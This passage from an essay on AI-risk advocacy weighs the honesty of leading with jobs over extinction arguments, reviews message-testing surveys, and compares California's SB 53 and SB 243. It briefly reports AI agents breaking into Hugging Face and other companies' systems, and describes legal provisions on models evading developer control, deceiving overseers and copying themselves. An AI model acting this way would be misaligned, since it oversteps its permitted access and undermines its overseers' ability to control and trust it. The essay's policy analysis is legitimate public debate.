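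The attack was real and most respondents had not heard of it, so the new message may well have left them better informed. But a test that measures agreement would also favour a true story that misled people, as long as it increased agreement. Andrew Ng objects to this way of choosing arguments in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, though he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction.

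The woman could test whether people understand her speech by reading it to twenty strangers, then asking them what she had claimed and why they thought she wanted the law. She has to ask about her motive because all twenty might understand every sentence about the call centre and still get her motive wrong. If eighteen said she wanted to protect jobs, the speech would have failed, even if all twenty now supported licensing.

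Testing for understanding isn't neutral, either. One reader objected that anybody could roughly guess Palisade's research results from its opinions, and that its staff chose information partly to move people towards their conclusions. Someone at Palisade replied that researchers who suspect cigarettes cause cancer are also motivated to show it, but good ones still report negative results. The person in the November discussion was similarly happy to discuss experiments that weakened their organisation's claims, but admitted they would not lead with those when time was short.

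For the other check, the same person asked nearly every day whether an argument against AI, if made against social media, would have convinced them that social media had to be shut down.

Social media is a good comparison because many people think it has done harm but few want to abolish it. Online platforms took advertising from newspapers, for example, and many journalists lost their jobs. If the woman never wanted to close Facebook for that reason, then lost jobs alone don't convince her that a technology has to stop, and she shouldn't present them to the senator as if they did. If her reply is that AI may replace far more people, far faster, she should make that argument to the senator and give evidence for it, because one call centre isn't enough to establish it.

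The result also depends on what she is asking for. A licence is much milder than a shutdown, and she might have supported licences for social media companies. For someone who would have closed every platform, almost any argument passes. An argument can also pass without being the one that persuades her. If social media had taught thousands of people to make smallpox, most people would have wanted it closed, so the bioterrorism argument passes even for an advocate who mainly fears something else.

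### What each standard permits

Suppose the senator sees the woman to the door and says, "So you're here about jobs." She smiles and thanks him for his time.

| Standard | Talking only about jobs | Smiling when he says it |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing false | Allowed | Allowed, as long as she doesn't say yes |
| Misleading is generally no better than lying (Saul) | As bad as a lie if she meant to mislead him | About as bad as saying yes |
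| Predictably misleading someone is lying (Alfour) | A lie, unless he would have guessed | A lie |
| Give the reasons the setting leads people to expect | Depends on how she got the meeting and what he knows about her | Not allowed, because he has shown her his mistake |
| Offer only reasons you accept (Rawls) | Allowed if she thinks job losses justify the law | The same, though a smile is not very open |
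| Only the quality of the argument matters | Allowed | Allowed |
| Be honest about when you would mislead (Yudkowsky) | Probably allowed, if she would admit the practice when asked | Doubtful, since an unusually honest person would correct him |

She could satisfy every standard in the table by telling him that she thinks jobs are a good enough reason for the law but worries more about people losing control of AI altogether, provided that is true. Alfour would probably want her to say it in public as well.

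If she leaves that out, her speech is easier to defend than her smile. During the speech she may have been careless about what he would conclude. At the door he told her his conclusion, and she didn't correct him. To defend that, she would have to argue that her motives are none of his business, which is hard when she came to ask for his trust.

Even if everyone's life depends on the law and candour could lose her the senator's vote, she doesn't have the same excuse as someone who lies to the murderer at the door. The murderer wants the truth so that he can kill somebody, while the senator needs it to decide whether to support a law. And if the stakes justified letting him believe that she came about jobs, they would equally justify telling him that the call centre had dismissed all 400.

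## What message tests show about which arguments persuade

The woman who told the senator about the call centre chose jobs because Americans in a survey had ranked messages about jobs above messages about extinction. That ranking gives her a practical excuse only if the survey measured persuasion. If it measured something else, she may have misled him without making her case more persuasive.

### Four things a message can do

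A message about AI can affect readers in at least four ways. They may find it compelling, meaning that it holds their attention and seems important. They may also change their minds about how likely a danger is, take an action such as signing a petition, or come to support a particular law. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a reader can find a warning about rogue AI gripping without believing it, and someone terrified of losing her job may enroll in an evening course rather than support a new law.

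Polls mostly measure what people already think, so researchers need an experiment to show that a message caused those views. Suppose the woman's group gives a leaflet about jobs to 1,000 people chosen at random, a leaflet about extinction to another 1,000, and a leaflet about gardening to 1,000 more, then invites everyone to sign a petition for the licensing law. If 120 people sign after reading the jobs leaflet, 80 after the extinction leaflet and 50 after the gardening leaflet, then both AI leaflets worked, and the jobs leaflet worked better. But if 100 people had signed after the gardening leaflet, the extinction leaflet would have put people off. Without the gardening leaflet, the group would have only the 120 and the 80 to compare, and couldn't tell whether the extinction leaflet helped or hurt.

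The choice of outcome matters as much as the comparison group. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tests an AI system, built by researchers at the University of Michigan, that helps people write a story about their own lives in a future where some risk has come true. It compares writing the story with reading an ordinary short scenario. The two subjects tested were science funding and the security of satellites against hackers, not AI risk. Writing the story made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount in both, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). But it shifted attitudes to policy by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. A campaigner who had measured only how close each risk felt would have expected the same effect on policy attitudes from both.

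People can also be wrong about what would move them to act, so they may sincerely give a false answer when a survey asks which message would do it. When Shreedhar and colleagues asked people what kind of climate message would motivate them, they said a gentle and polite one. But according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, when the researchers tried the messages on 350,000 people, urgent messages worked better, and so did telling people what to do instead of asking them.

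### The October 2025 ranking

The survey behind the woman's choice appears in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 people across the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

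The researchers wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They used *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four messages drawn at random from the 18.

MaxDiff has an advantage over asking people to rate each message separately because it makes them choose between messages. When people rate messages separately, they can give everything a high mark. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), majorities of Americans thought the risks of superhuman AI were good reasons not to develop it, but majorities also thought its benefits were good reasons to develop it. Campaigners on either side could quote the results that support them.

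Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest overall. The researchers suspect that worries about the cost of living helped the messages about jobs, and that worries about global security helped those about weapons.

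Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message can lower the theme's average a lot. In one of the mental health messages, the speaker says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero instead of negative. Bad wording could also have lowered the average for existential risk, although the researchers found that a message's theme mattered more than its style. The three messages about children did about equally well, so that result depends less on the wording of any one message.

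The ranking also varied between groups. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. Messages about inequality did especially well with people aged 25 to 34, and messages about mental health with those aged 35 to 44. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The paper's abstract ranks existential risk lowest "across all demographics", but the results section puts it last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Fourth is still a poor result, but the difference is relevant to a campaigner who mostly speaks to students.

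Jobs therefore came first in a survey about taking action, even though people in the focus groups rarely connected their work with politics. Children may be the safer topic for a campaigner, because participants treated the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots as examples of the worst that could happen, and the researchers think both parties see children's safety as their concern.

### Why the lowest message may still persuade

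The simplest way to score a MaxDiff test is to take the number of times people chose a message as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. The score runs from −1 to +1.

Suppose one respondent answers five questions about five messages. Each question shows her four of the messages and leaves out a different one. She always prefers jobs, then children, weapons, inequality and extinction. The last two columns give two invented sets of results that could occur if everyone shared her preferences. Each figure is how many more people in every 100 would sign a petition after reading the message than after reading about gardening.

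| Message | Shown | Best | Worst | Score | Extra signatures (A) | Extra signatures (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4 | 4 | 0 | +1.00 | 12 | 3 |
| Children | 4 | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | 11 | 2 |
| Weapons | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 10 | 1 |
| Inequality | 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 9 | 0 |
| Extinction | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1.00 | 8 | −5 |

In case A, the message about extinction works well, but the other messages work slightly better. In case B, it drives people away. MaxDiff produces the same scores in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from the scores which case is true.

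The 1,063 Americans together answered 15,945 questions, choosing one best and one worst message each time. When every message appears equally often, this makes the scores add up to zero, as they do in the table. Some messages therefore had to score below zero, however persuasive all of them were.

A message's score also depends on the messages it is tested against. If the respondent had seen a message about AI writing better spam instead of the one about jobs, and had cared least about spam, the extinction message's score would have risen from −1 to −0.25 with the same wording.

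A relative ranking of messages is what a campaigner needs when she has room for only one headline, provided it ranks them by what she wants them to achieve. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* goes further and concludes that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", which the ranking doesn't establish. The ranking is a reason to put jobs on the poster, but it doesn't give her any reason to avoid mentioning extinction once someone stops to talk.

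### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns?

Some critics worry that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's possible benefits.

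The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it but no less concerned about present harms. Whatever they read, people worried more about problems such as job losses and biased decisions than about extinction.

Advocates who want to start with present harms can point out that people still worry more about these harms even after reading about catastrophe. Advocates of candour can reply that the warnings raised people's fears without damaging anyone else's cause. If most people dismissed reminders of death, as the theory behind the MaxDiff paper predicts, the headlines should have had trouble raising concern.

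But the experiments measured concern, and someone who reports more fear just after reading an alarming headline may forget about it by the evening. The absence of crowding out also doesn't show that concern about one risk increases concern about another. An advocate who hopes that parents worried about chatbots will come to worry about superintelligence needs separate evidence for that.

A full explanation may persuade people more than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject tended to change their estimates more. Afterwards, 96% of those who answered agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

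This audience was unusual. Its median estimate was already 50% before anyone spoke, while the median American in *Beliefs about the end of humanity* put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. The questions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that wide. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone. There was no comparison group, and some people may have given a higher number because they knew the event's purpose. The event is better evidence that a long explanation can move interested people than that it would move a shopper who takes a leaflet.

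### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey of Americans, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a later survey that asked a new sample whether they agreed and why. In that survey, 31.2% disagreed.

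Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more. Many of them objected to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics, and others brought up climate change. Another 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said that it was not a threat yet. One complained that Siri still couldn't take down his text messages reliably. Only 8.8% said that people would keep AI under control, and 2.9% mentioned science fiction. (An answer could contain more than one of these reasons.)

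Several of these people agreed with the campaigners more than their answers suggest. Some thought AI could do serious harm but that "extinction" overstated it, and others might have accepted the warning if it had not mentioned nuclear war. Rethink Priorities suggested that comparisons with other threats might provoke a backlash, but could not tell whether the comparisons had made anyone less worried about AI. It would have been useful to test the original against a leaflet that kept "extinction" but dropped the comparison.

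As with Drexler's critics, removing a stated objection may not change anyone's mind. The answers also date from 2023, and someone who thought then that AI was too weak to worry about might answer differently now that AI agents have broken into real companies' systems.

Even people who agree with the statement may seldom think about it. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked British adults in 2024 to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. An estimated 9% would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons and 37% for pandemics. These surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But campaigners shouldn't assume that because most people agree AI could be an extinction risk, most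 people have it in mind.

People do seem able to bear thinking about extinction, though. In the five studies in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, people thought that preventing extinction should be a priority and deserved far more resources than it gets. Perhaps they accept the goal but don't see AI as the likely cause of extinction, or don't see what they could do to prevent it.

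### Reading about a harm and acting on it

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, set out to measure action as well as opinion. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes experiments in which different people would read about different harms. The researchers would record what the readers said they would do and whether they took steps such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

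The lab's randomised trial of March 2026 appears to have come out of this plan. The researchers committed to their methods in advance and tested 3,467 British adults. The technology founder who wants conversations about AI to begin with visible harm has summarised the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored highest at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

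This is probably the best evidence for starting with visible harms. Extinction came last in both the United States and Britain, and the British test used a different method, so the American result is unlikely to be a quirk of MaxDiff. But jobs, which came first in the American test, did much worse in Britain, where the winner was a theme the American test had not included. So a campaigner can't assume that the top message in one country will work best in another.

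A score of 14 places extinction below the other harms on the lab's index, but it does not mean that 14% of people would act. The founder gives one petition figure for all the participants together, and that figure alone does not show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than people who read about jobs.

How much people worry about a harm is a poor guide to whether they will act on it. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in the UK worry about AI's economic impact and one in five think it will cause civil unrest. Yet jobs were only a middling reason to act in Social Change Lab's trial. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that the lab found the greatest concern about AI-enabled warfare, from which the network concludes that protest against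 it is most likely. But in the trial, environmental harms were the strongest reason to act. The network may be describing another study, or the same people may have been most afraid of war but most willing to act against a data centre.

The founder also compares two real campaigns. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is not quite fair, since it takes a minute to sign a petition and most of a day to march through London. The people in Pennsylvania were also opposing a particular building, which local officials could stop, and they might have opposed a quarry just as readily.

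### Naming who is responsible

Messages differ in more than their theme. In 2026, *UK Compass*, a report on British opinion, ran dial tests of five policy messages. The strongest messages named who was responsible, the choice those people were making, what was at stake and what should be done about it.

Similarly, in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, American voters' net agreement (the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed) was highest for statements that AI is working against ordinary workers and in favour of a rich elite. Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has ever created, and 31% disagreed.

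FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends almost the opposite, moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm. The institute wants the public to understand that people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public good, and stories about villains may be a poor way to teach that, even if audiences like them. Whether this advice conflicts with the other findings depends on what a campaigner wants from her audience.

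These results suggest that a fairer test of the extinction argument would use a message that names someone responsible and proposes a remedy. Soares does both when he says that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and then demands that they stop. If a message like "AI could end humanity" loses to one about an employer who replaced 300 people, the lack of a culprit and a remedy may explain the loss more than the topic of extinction does.

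### What the lawmakers' signatures show

ControlAI has made the best-documented attempt to persuade politicians with the risk of extinction. It has briefed more than 140 lawmakers, and more than 100 British parliamentarians support its statement.

The ratio of supporters to briefings, seven in ten, does not show what share of lawmakers the briefings persuaded. Some supporters may have signed without a briefing, and some who were briefed may already have agreed. The lawmakers who accepted a meeting were presumably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email. A polite, well-prepared visitor might also have collected many signatures for a statement about something else.

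To measure the effect of the word "extinction", ControlAI would have had to divide similar lawmakers into two groups at random, asking one to sign the extinction statement and the other to sign a statement that made the same request on different grounds, such as child safety. If 50 of 70 had signed the extinction statement and 65 of 70 the other, mentioning extinction would have lost the campaign 15 signatures. The reverse result would have meant that the word gained 15 signatures, and that the advisers who warned García Martínez against it were even more mistaken than they already appear. Campaigns would be reluctant to run this experiment on members of Parliament, who talk to each other and might compare the statements.

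The signatures show at least that some British politicians will put their names to the subject. An advocate who avoids it because she thinks no politician will do so is mistaken, at least about Britain. Surveys of the public don't count against this, since a survey respondent reads only a sentence, while a lawmaker in a briefing can ask questions for half an hour.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

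All the public surveys and trials above took place before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The clearest evidence of what has changed since is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The firm held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and again on 13 and 20 August.

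After the August script replaced the warnings from company heads with the story of the attack, risks that had sounded like scaremongering seemed plausible to people, and many were horrified.

The attack had already happened when the July groups met, but people changed their minds only after somebody told them about it and explained why it mattered.

The August script, though, began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy before telling the story of the Hugging Face attack. It then moved on to people using AI to cause catastrophes or seize power, and to AI itself threatening humanity, and ended with the regulations that would help. Engagious had expected that starting with familiar problems would establish enough credibility to raise the frightening ones, but found that this was not enough without a real example. Both people who want to start with present harms and people who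 want to talk about extinction can therefore cite the script in their favour. Nobody knows how a script that began with the attack would have done.

The researchers also made other changes between the rounds. They replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which respondents did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. They also admitted in the script that the risks sounded like Hollywood. Respondents then brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* themselves, and the researchers think the films gave them a familiar reference point. Any of these changes might have helped, and no group heard the new script without the story. Engagious also gives no scores or participant numbers.

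Messages about loss of control probably do better now than they did in October 2025, if they come with a true story about AI agents getting out of control. We would need a new MaxDiff test to find out whether they now do better than messages about jobs, and a randomised trial to find out whether they get anyone to act.

The argument made less difference to the groups' views on policy. In July, respondents who worried about catastrophe and those who didn't all supported the six measures the researchers described. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, an emergency "kill switch" and stronger export controls on chips. Conservatives were more willing to accept these specific rules than "more regulation" in general. Some of the conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of those men supported a binding international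 agreement.

An advocate for one of these six measures may not need to persuade the public that AI could kill everyone. But the six did not include a halt to training more powerful systems, the policy Soares wants, so the groups' support for them is not evidence that people would back a halt without sharing his fear.

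## Whether a different reason leads to the right policy

Voters can back a law without sharing an advocate's fear, but the people who write it will try to fix the problem they have heard about. Suppose the state senator is moved by the woman's speech about the call centre, and two months later he introduces a bill that gives each of the 300 former staff a year's pay and a place on a training course. The bill is a generous response to what she said, but she wanted to require companies to get a licence before training more powerful models, and nothing in his bill would keep such a model under human control. If she complains, he can fairly say that his bill would help the people she told him about, and sooner than hers would.

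### Spillover and capture

Trippenbach and colleagues know that this can happen, but they think campaigners can avoid it. Their main example is the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. To prevent more of these deaths, a government could require companies to test their models before release, admit independent auditors, accept liability for harm, publish what they know, and leave employees free to report dangers. None of these rules has to be about suicide. Once auditors have the right to examine a company's models to protect children, lawmakers could also tell them to check whether the models deceive their overseers. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for this kind of *spillover*, in which rules won on familiar harms also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

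They compare it to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into one lasting agenda. They admit that the comparison is a heuristic, not a prediction. Lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots, or the industry might fight back by calling the whole subject a moral panic. So they advise campaigners to keep working after an early win.

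Spillover can fail in two ways. Lawmakers might choose a cheaper, narrower rule that satisfies the public over a general one, such as an audit requirement. Even if they do require audits, these might not help prevent loss of control if they only examine parental controls.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects the concerns that draw people into such a movement to take it over. He argues that loss of control has never caught on as a political platform, so anyone building a popular movement will have to draw on people's feelings about work, inequality, the environment and technology companies. When leaders struggle to say what members should demand to prevent a catastrophe, he expects members to demand something easier to understand.

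Suppose a coalition has 100 active members in the senator's district. Sixty joined because of jobs, 30 because of children and 10 because of loss of control. The senator can satisfy the first 90 by offering retraining and an age limit, which puts little burden on the AI companies. To satisfy the other 10, he would have to fight those companies over how they train their models. He will probably settle for satisfying the 90. Leicht argues that politicians act for a movement when they expect it to reward them for a particular policy, and these 10 can't promise the senator the votes of the other 90.

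Leicht also thinks the right demands change too often for a movement to keep up. A movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be asking for something unworkable. Experts can revise a demand quickly, but volunteers who marched for the old one may feel betrayed. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can measure how much a law has reduced the risk of extinction, so leaders can't easily show volunteers that a new demand is better than the old one.

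He contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with many different reasons behind a single demand. He says that AI safety has no demand of that size. Soares and PauseAI would disagree, since both want a halt. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that his group welcomes people with all sorts of worries about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions. This makes a coalition harder to placate with something like a training course, because its members joined to demand something else. But someone who wants a pause only to protect her job may still leave once she feels her job is safe. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, also told Transformer that passionate people who understand the situation poorly would overwhelm any broad alliance. His example was the water that data centres use.

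Leicht would rather leave the catastrophic risks to experts and let separate, narrowly focused groups campaign on issues such as copyright, work or children. He praises Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse imagery. But experts without public support have a mixed record. Transformer credits their quiet approach with the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI and with testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. The Trump administration then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its rules.

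One of the clearest victories Leicht describes came from people with mixed motives. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, and 99 senators voted to remove it after public opposition, which Stephen Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn helped to voice. The moratorium would presumably have blocked state laws about catastrophic risk as well as those about children, so people who cared only about children protected both. But the opponents only had to agree that the moratorium was bad. Agreeing on what a new law should contain is much harder, because what people want in it depends a good deal on which argument persuaded them.

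### Jobs

McCoy of Humans First puts jobs near the top of his list, and statements by the heads of AI companies have helped keep the subject in the news.

The facts support a modest version of the argument. In a November 2025 paper, Trippenbach and colleagues described American unemployment as low, at 4.2%, but noted that some studies were starting to show AI displacing entry-level work. The evidence in late 2026 still points more to young people having a harder start in occupations exposed to AI than to mass unemployment. An advocate can say that AI is making it harder for some people to find a first job, but should present any claim that it will put most people out of work as a forecast.

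Surveys find that more than 60% of Europeans view AI and robots at work positively, although 84% want them managed carefully. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that European countries generally protect workers better than the United States does. If people accept AI more readily when their incomes are safe, a campaign that wins such protections may also make the public more willing to let AI advance. A government that funded a basic income by taxing AI companies would also have a financial interest in their growth.

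None of this makes income support a bad policy. An advocate who fears that people will slowly lose influence as AI replaces them might want it too, although a monthly payment would not restore anyone's power to strike. But income support does nothing about an AI system that resists correction. The licence the woman asked for isn't a natural answer to job losses either, because the AI that replaced the call-centre staff already exists, and a licence for training future models would not bring their jobs back.

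### Children

Parents whose children died have made the argument from children most forcefully, and Senator Steve Padilla has turned it into legislation in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), which summarizes one of his bills for members about to vote on it, describes a 14-year-old in Florida and a teenager in Southern California who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. In a Texas case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to hurt himself.

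These cases are serious, but the public knows them mostly from lawsuits and news reports, which can't show how common such harm is. The same summary cites a survey in which people who used ChatGPT as a companion reported greater loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to want a companion. So the facts firmly support the claim that chatbots can fail a child in danger, but they are much weaker support for claims about a whole generation.

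Politicians have responded to this argument. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) counts more than two dozen state laws in 2026 on children's safety on social media and AI.

The obvious remedy is to keep children away from chatbots. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* describes a 2025 bill that Newsom vetoed. It would have banned companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations with them.

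That bill was more relevant to fears about loss of control than it seems. To ensure that a chatbot never encourages self-harm, a company has to be able to control what it does, however strangely a user behaves. If the bill had become law, companies might have spent heavily on learning to do this. But they could also have complied by checking ages and locking teenagers out, which would probably have been cheaper and would have taught them nothing about controlling their models. An age limit also can't protect anyone from a system that causes harm without talking to a child.

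### Bioweapons

The bioweapons argument is common among advocates in Washington, and the conservative groups that wrote to President Trump in 2026 also used it. A campaigner's motives aren't evidence of whether AI would help a terrorist, so calling the argument a pretext, as some critics do, doesn't refute it.

The relevant danger is the help a model adds beyond what a determined person could find anyway. SB 53, a 2025 California law on catastrophic risk, makes the same distinction. It counts expert-level help in making a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk, but excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from other sources (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). This added help is harder to measure than unemployment. Researchers can test whether a model knows the biology, but making a weapon also takes practical skill, and no responsible researcher would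 let novices try to make a real one. The California legislature found only that "there is concern" that advanced AI could have such capabilities. An advocate can honestly call the danger serious and plausible, but she should not talk as if an attack had already shown it.

To stop terrorists, lawmakers can require companies that sell DNA to screen their orders. They can also restrict *open models*, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Screening would do nothing about a system that escapes human control. Restrictions on open models might help a little, because a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own machines. But a company could still build any model it liked if it didn't release it. Leicht warns that confining advanced models to internal use can look like a win for safety but be counterproductive. Someone worried about loss of control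 needs rules about what happens inside the company, possibly before anyone outside knows that a model exists.

### China

The argument from China rests on a real competition between the two countries, but that competition doesn't show what the Chinese government would do with a more powerful system. Leicht also says that which policies would work keeps changing with conditions such as the strength of Chinese models.

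Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead, and thorough safety tests on a new model would take six months. Export controls on chips then slow the Chinese companies until the lead is 18 months. An advocate worried about losing control of AI would want to use six of those months for tests. A lawmaker who has heard only that America must beat China would rather keep all 18, and might think the tests would waste the six months that the controls added.

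Cruz and Vance both cited China as a reason not to slow American companies down. The Trump administration already wanted faster development in 2025, so the argument reached many officials who were ready to draw that conclusion. But most of the conservative men in the 2026 dial tests who feared China supported a binding international agreement.

Protection against theft may be the most useful policy to come out of this argument. According to AGORA, SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain how they stop people inside or outside the company from altering or copying unreleased models without permission. Precautions against spies could also make it harder for a model to copy itself to another computer.

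| Lead argument | What the facts support in late 2026 | Remedy it suggests | What someone worried about loss of control would still want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | A harder start for some young workers; mass unemployment is a forecast | Retraining and income support | Limits on training more powerful models |
| Children | Serious individual cases, but no good count of them | Age limits and parental controls | Tests of models that children never use |
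| Bioweapons | A plausible danger that is hard to measure | DNA screening and limits on open models | Rules for models that stay inside the company |
| China | Real competition, but uncertain intentions | Export controls, protection from theft, or building faster | Time for safety tests and an agreement that includes China |

### Two California laws from one autumn

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and SB 243, on companion chatbots, two weeks later. Supporters of SB 53 cited catastrophic risk, and supporters of SB 243 cited harm to children, so the two laws give some idea of what policies each argument can lead to.

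The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 53 the country's first law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models, and describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of it. SB 53 applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each model they release, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

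All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. If a large developer breaks the rules, the Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation.

The definition of catastrophic risk matters most to someone worried about loss of control. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model might contribute by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

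If the legislators had heard only about terrorists, they might have listed only weapons risks. A company could then have published a framework that covered pathogens but not whether its models might escape control. SB 53 also requires companies to address the risk that a model will evade their oversight during internal use. A legislator thinking about terrorists using chatbots would have had little reason to require that.

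SB 53 is still far weaker than what Soares wants. Companies write their own frameworks and can do their own assessments. They have to say how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to have an independent audit, and the state gets no power to stop anyone from training a model. The incident-reporting rules also have a gap. If a model escapes but injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, the company has to report it only if the model deceived the company to get around its controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and clearly increased the risk of catastrophe by doing so. That exempts many near misses, which are the incidents a worried regulator would most want to hear about.

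SB 243 is much shorter. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell people that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. A company may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and it must publish the details. It must tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Companies must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. People can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them.

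Almost nothing in this law would also help with other AI risks. It contains no rules on risk assessment before release, independent audits or whistleblowers, and companies are liable only for violating the duties it does impose. From July 2027 they will report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention. The law limits these reports to each company's protocols on suicide and how often it referred users to crisis services, so they couldn't include evidence that a model had deceived its developer.

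The ban on offering a chatbot without a protocol is the part most worth copying. It requires a company to have a safeguard before operating, and someone worried about loss of control would like lawmakers to apply the same principle to much more dangerous systems.

An earlier, stronger version of SB 243 required regular audits by an independent third party and public summaries of the results, according to the California State Assembly's summary. On 4 September 2025, legislators replaced the audits with reports that companies write themselves. The Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support and warned that the amended version would give parents "a false sense of protection", according to the California Legislature's summary. Trippenbach and colleagues feared shallow rules that calm the public, and this had already happened in California before they published.

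The argument from children may have won more votes. The state Senate gave final approval to SB 243 by 33 votes to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), and to SB 53 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). But the SB 243 vote came about a week after legislators removed the bill's audits, and a bill that requires less is easier to support. SB 53 also passed comfortably without the extra votes. It became law by the end of September 2025, which showed that legislators would pass a law about AI escaping human control.

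### Adam's Law

The best evidence for spillover came a year later. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed more than ten bills on children's safety online, including SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Campaigners had kept pushing for legislation after SB 243. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), proposed in January, included independent audits with reports to the state. In April, the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026) presented new chatbot bills, including SB 1119, as building on SB 243, Padilla's law from the year before.

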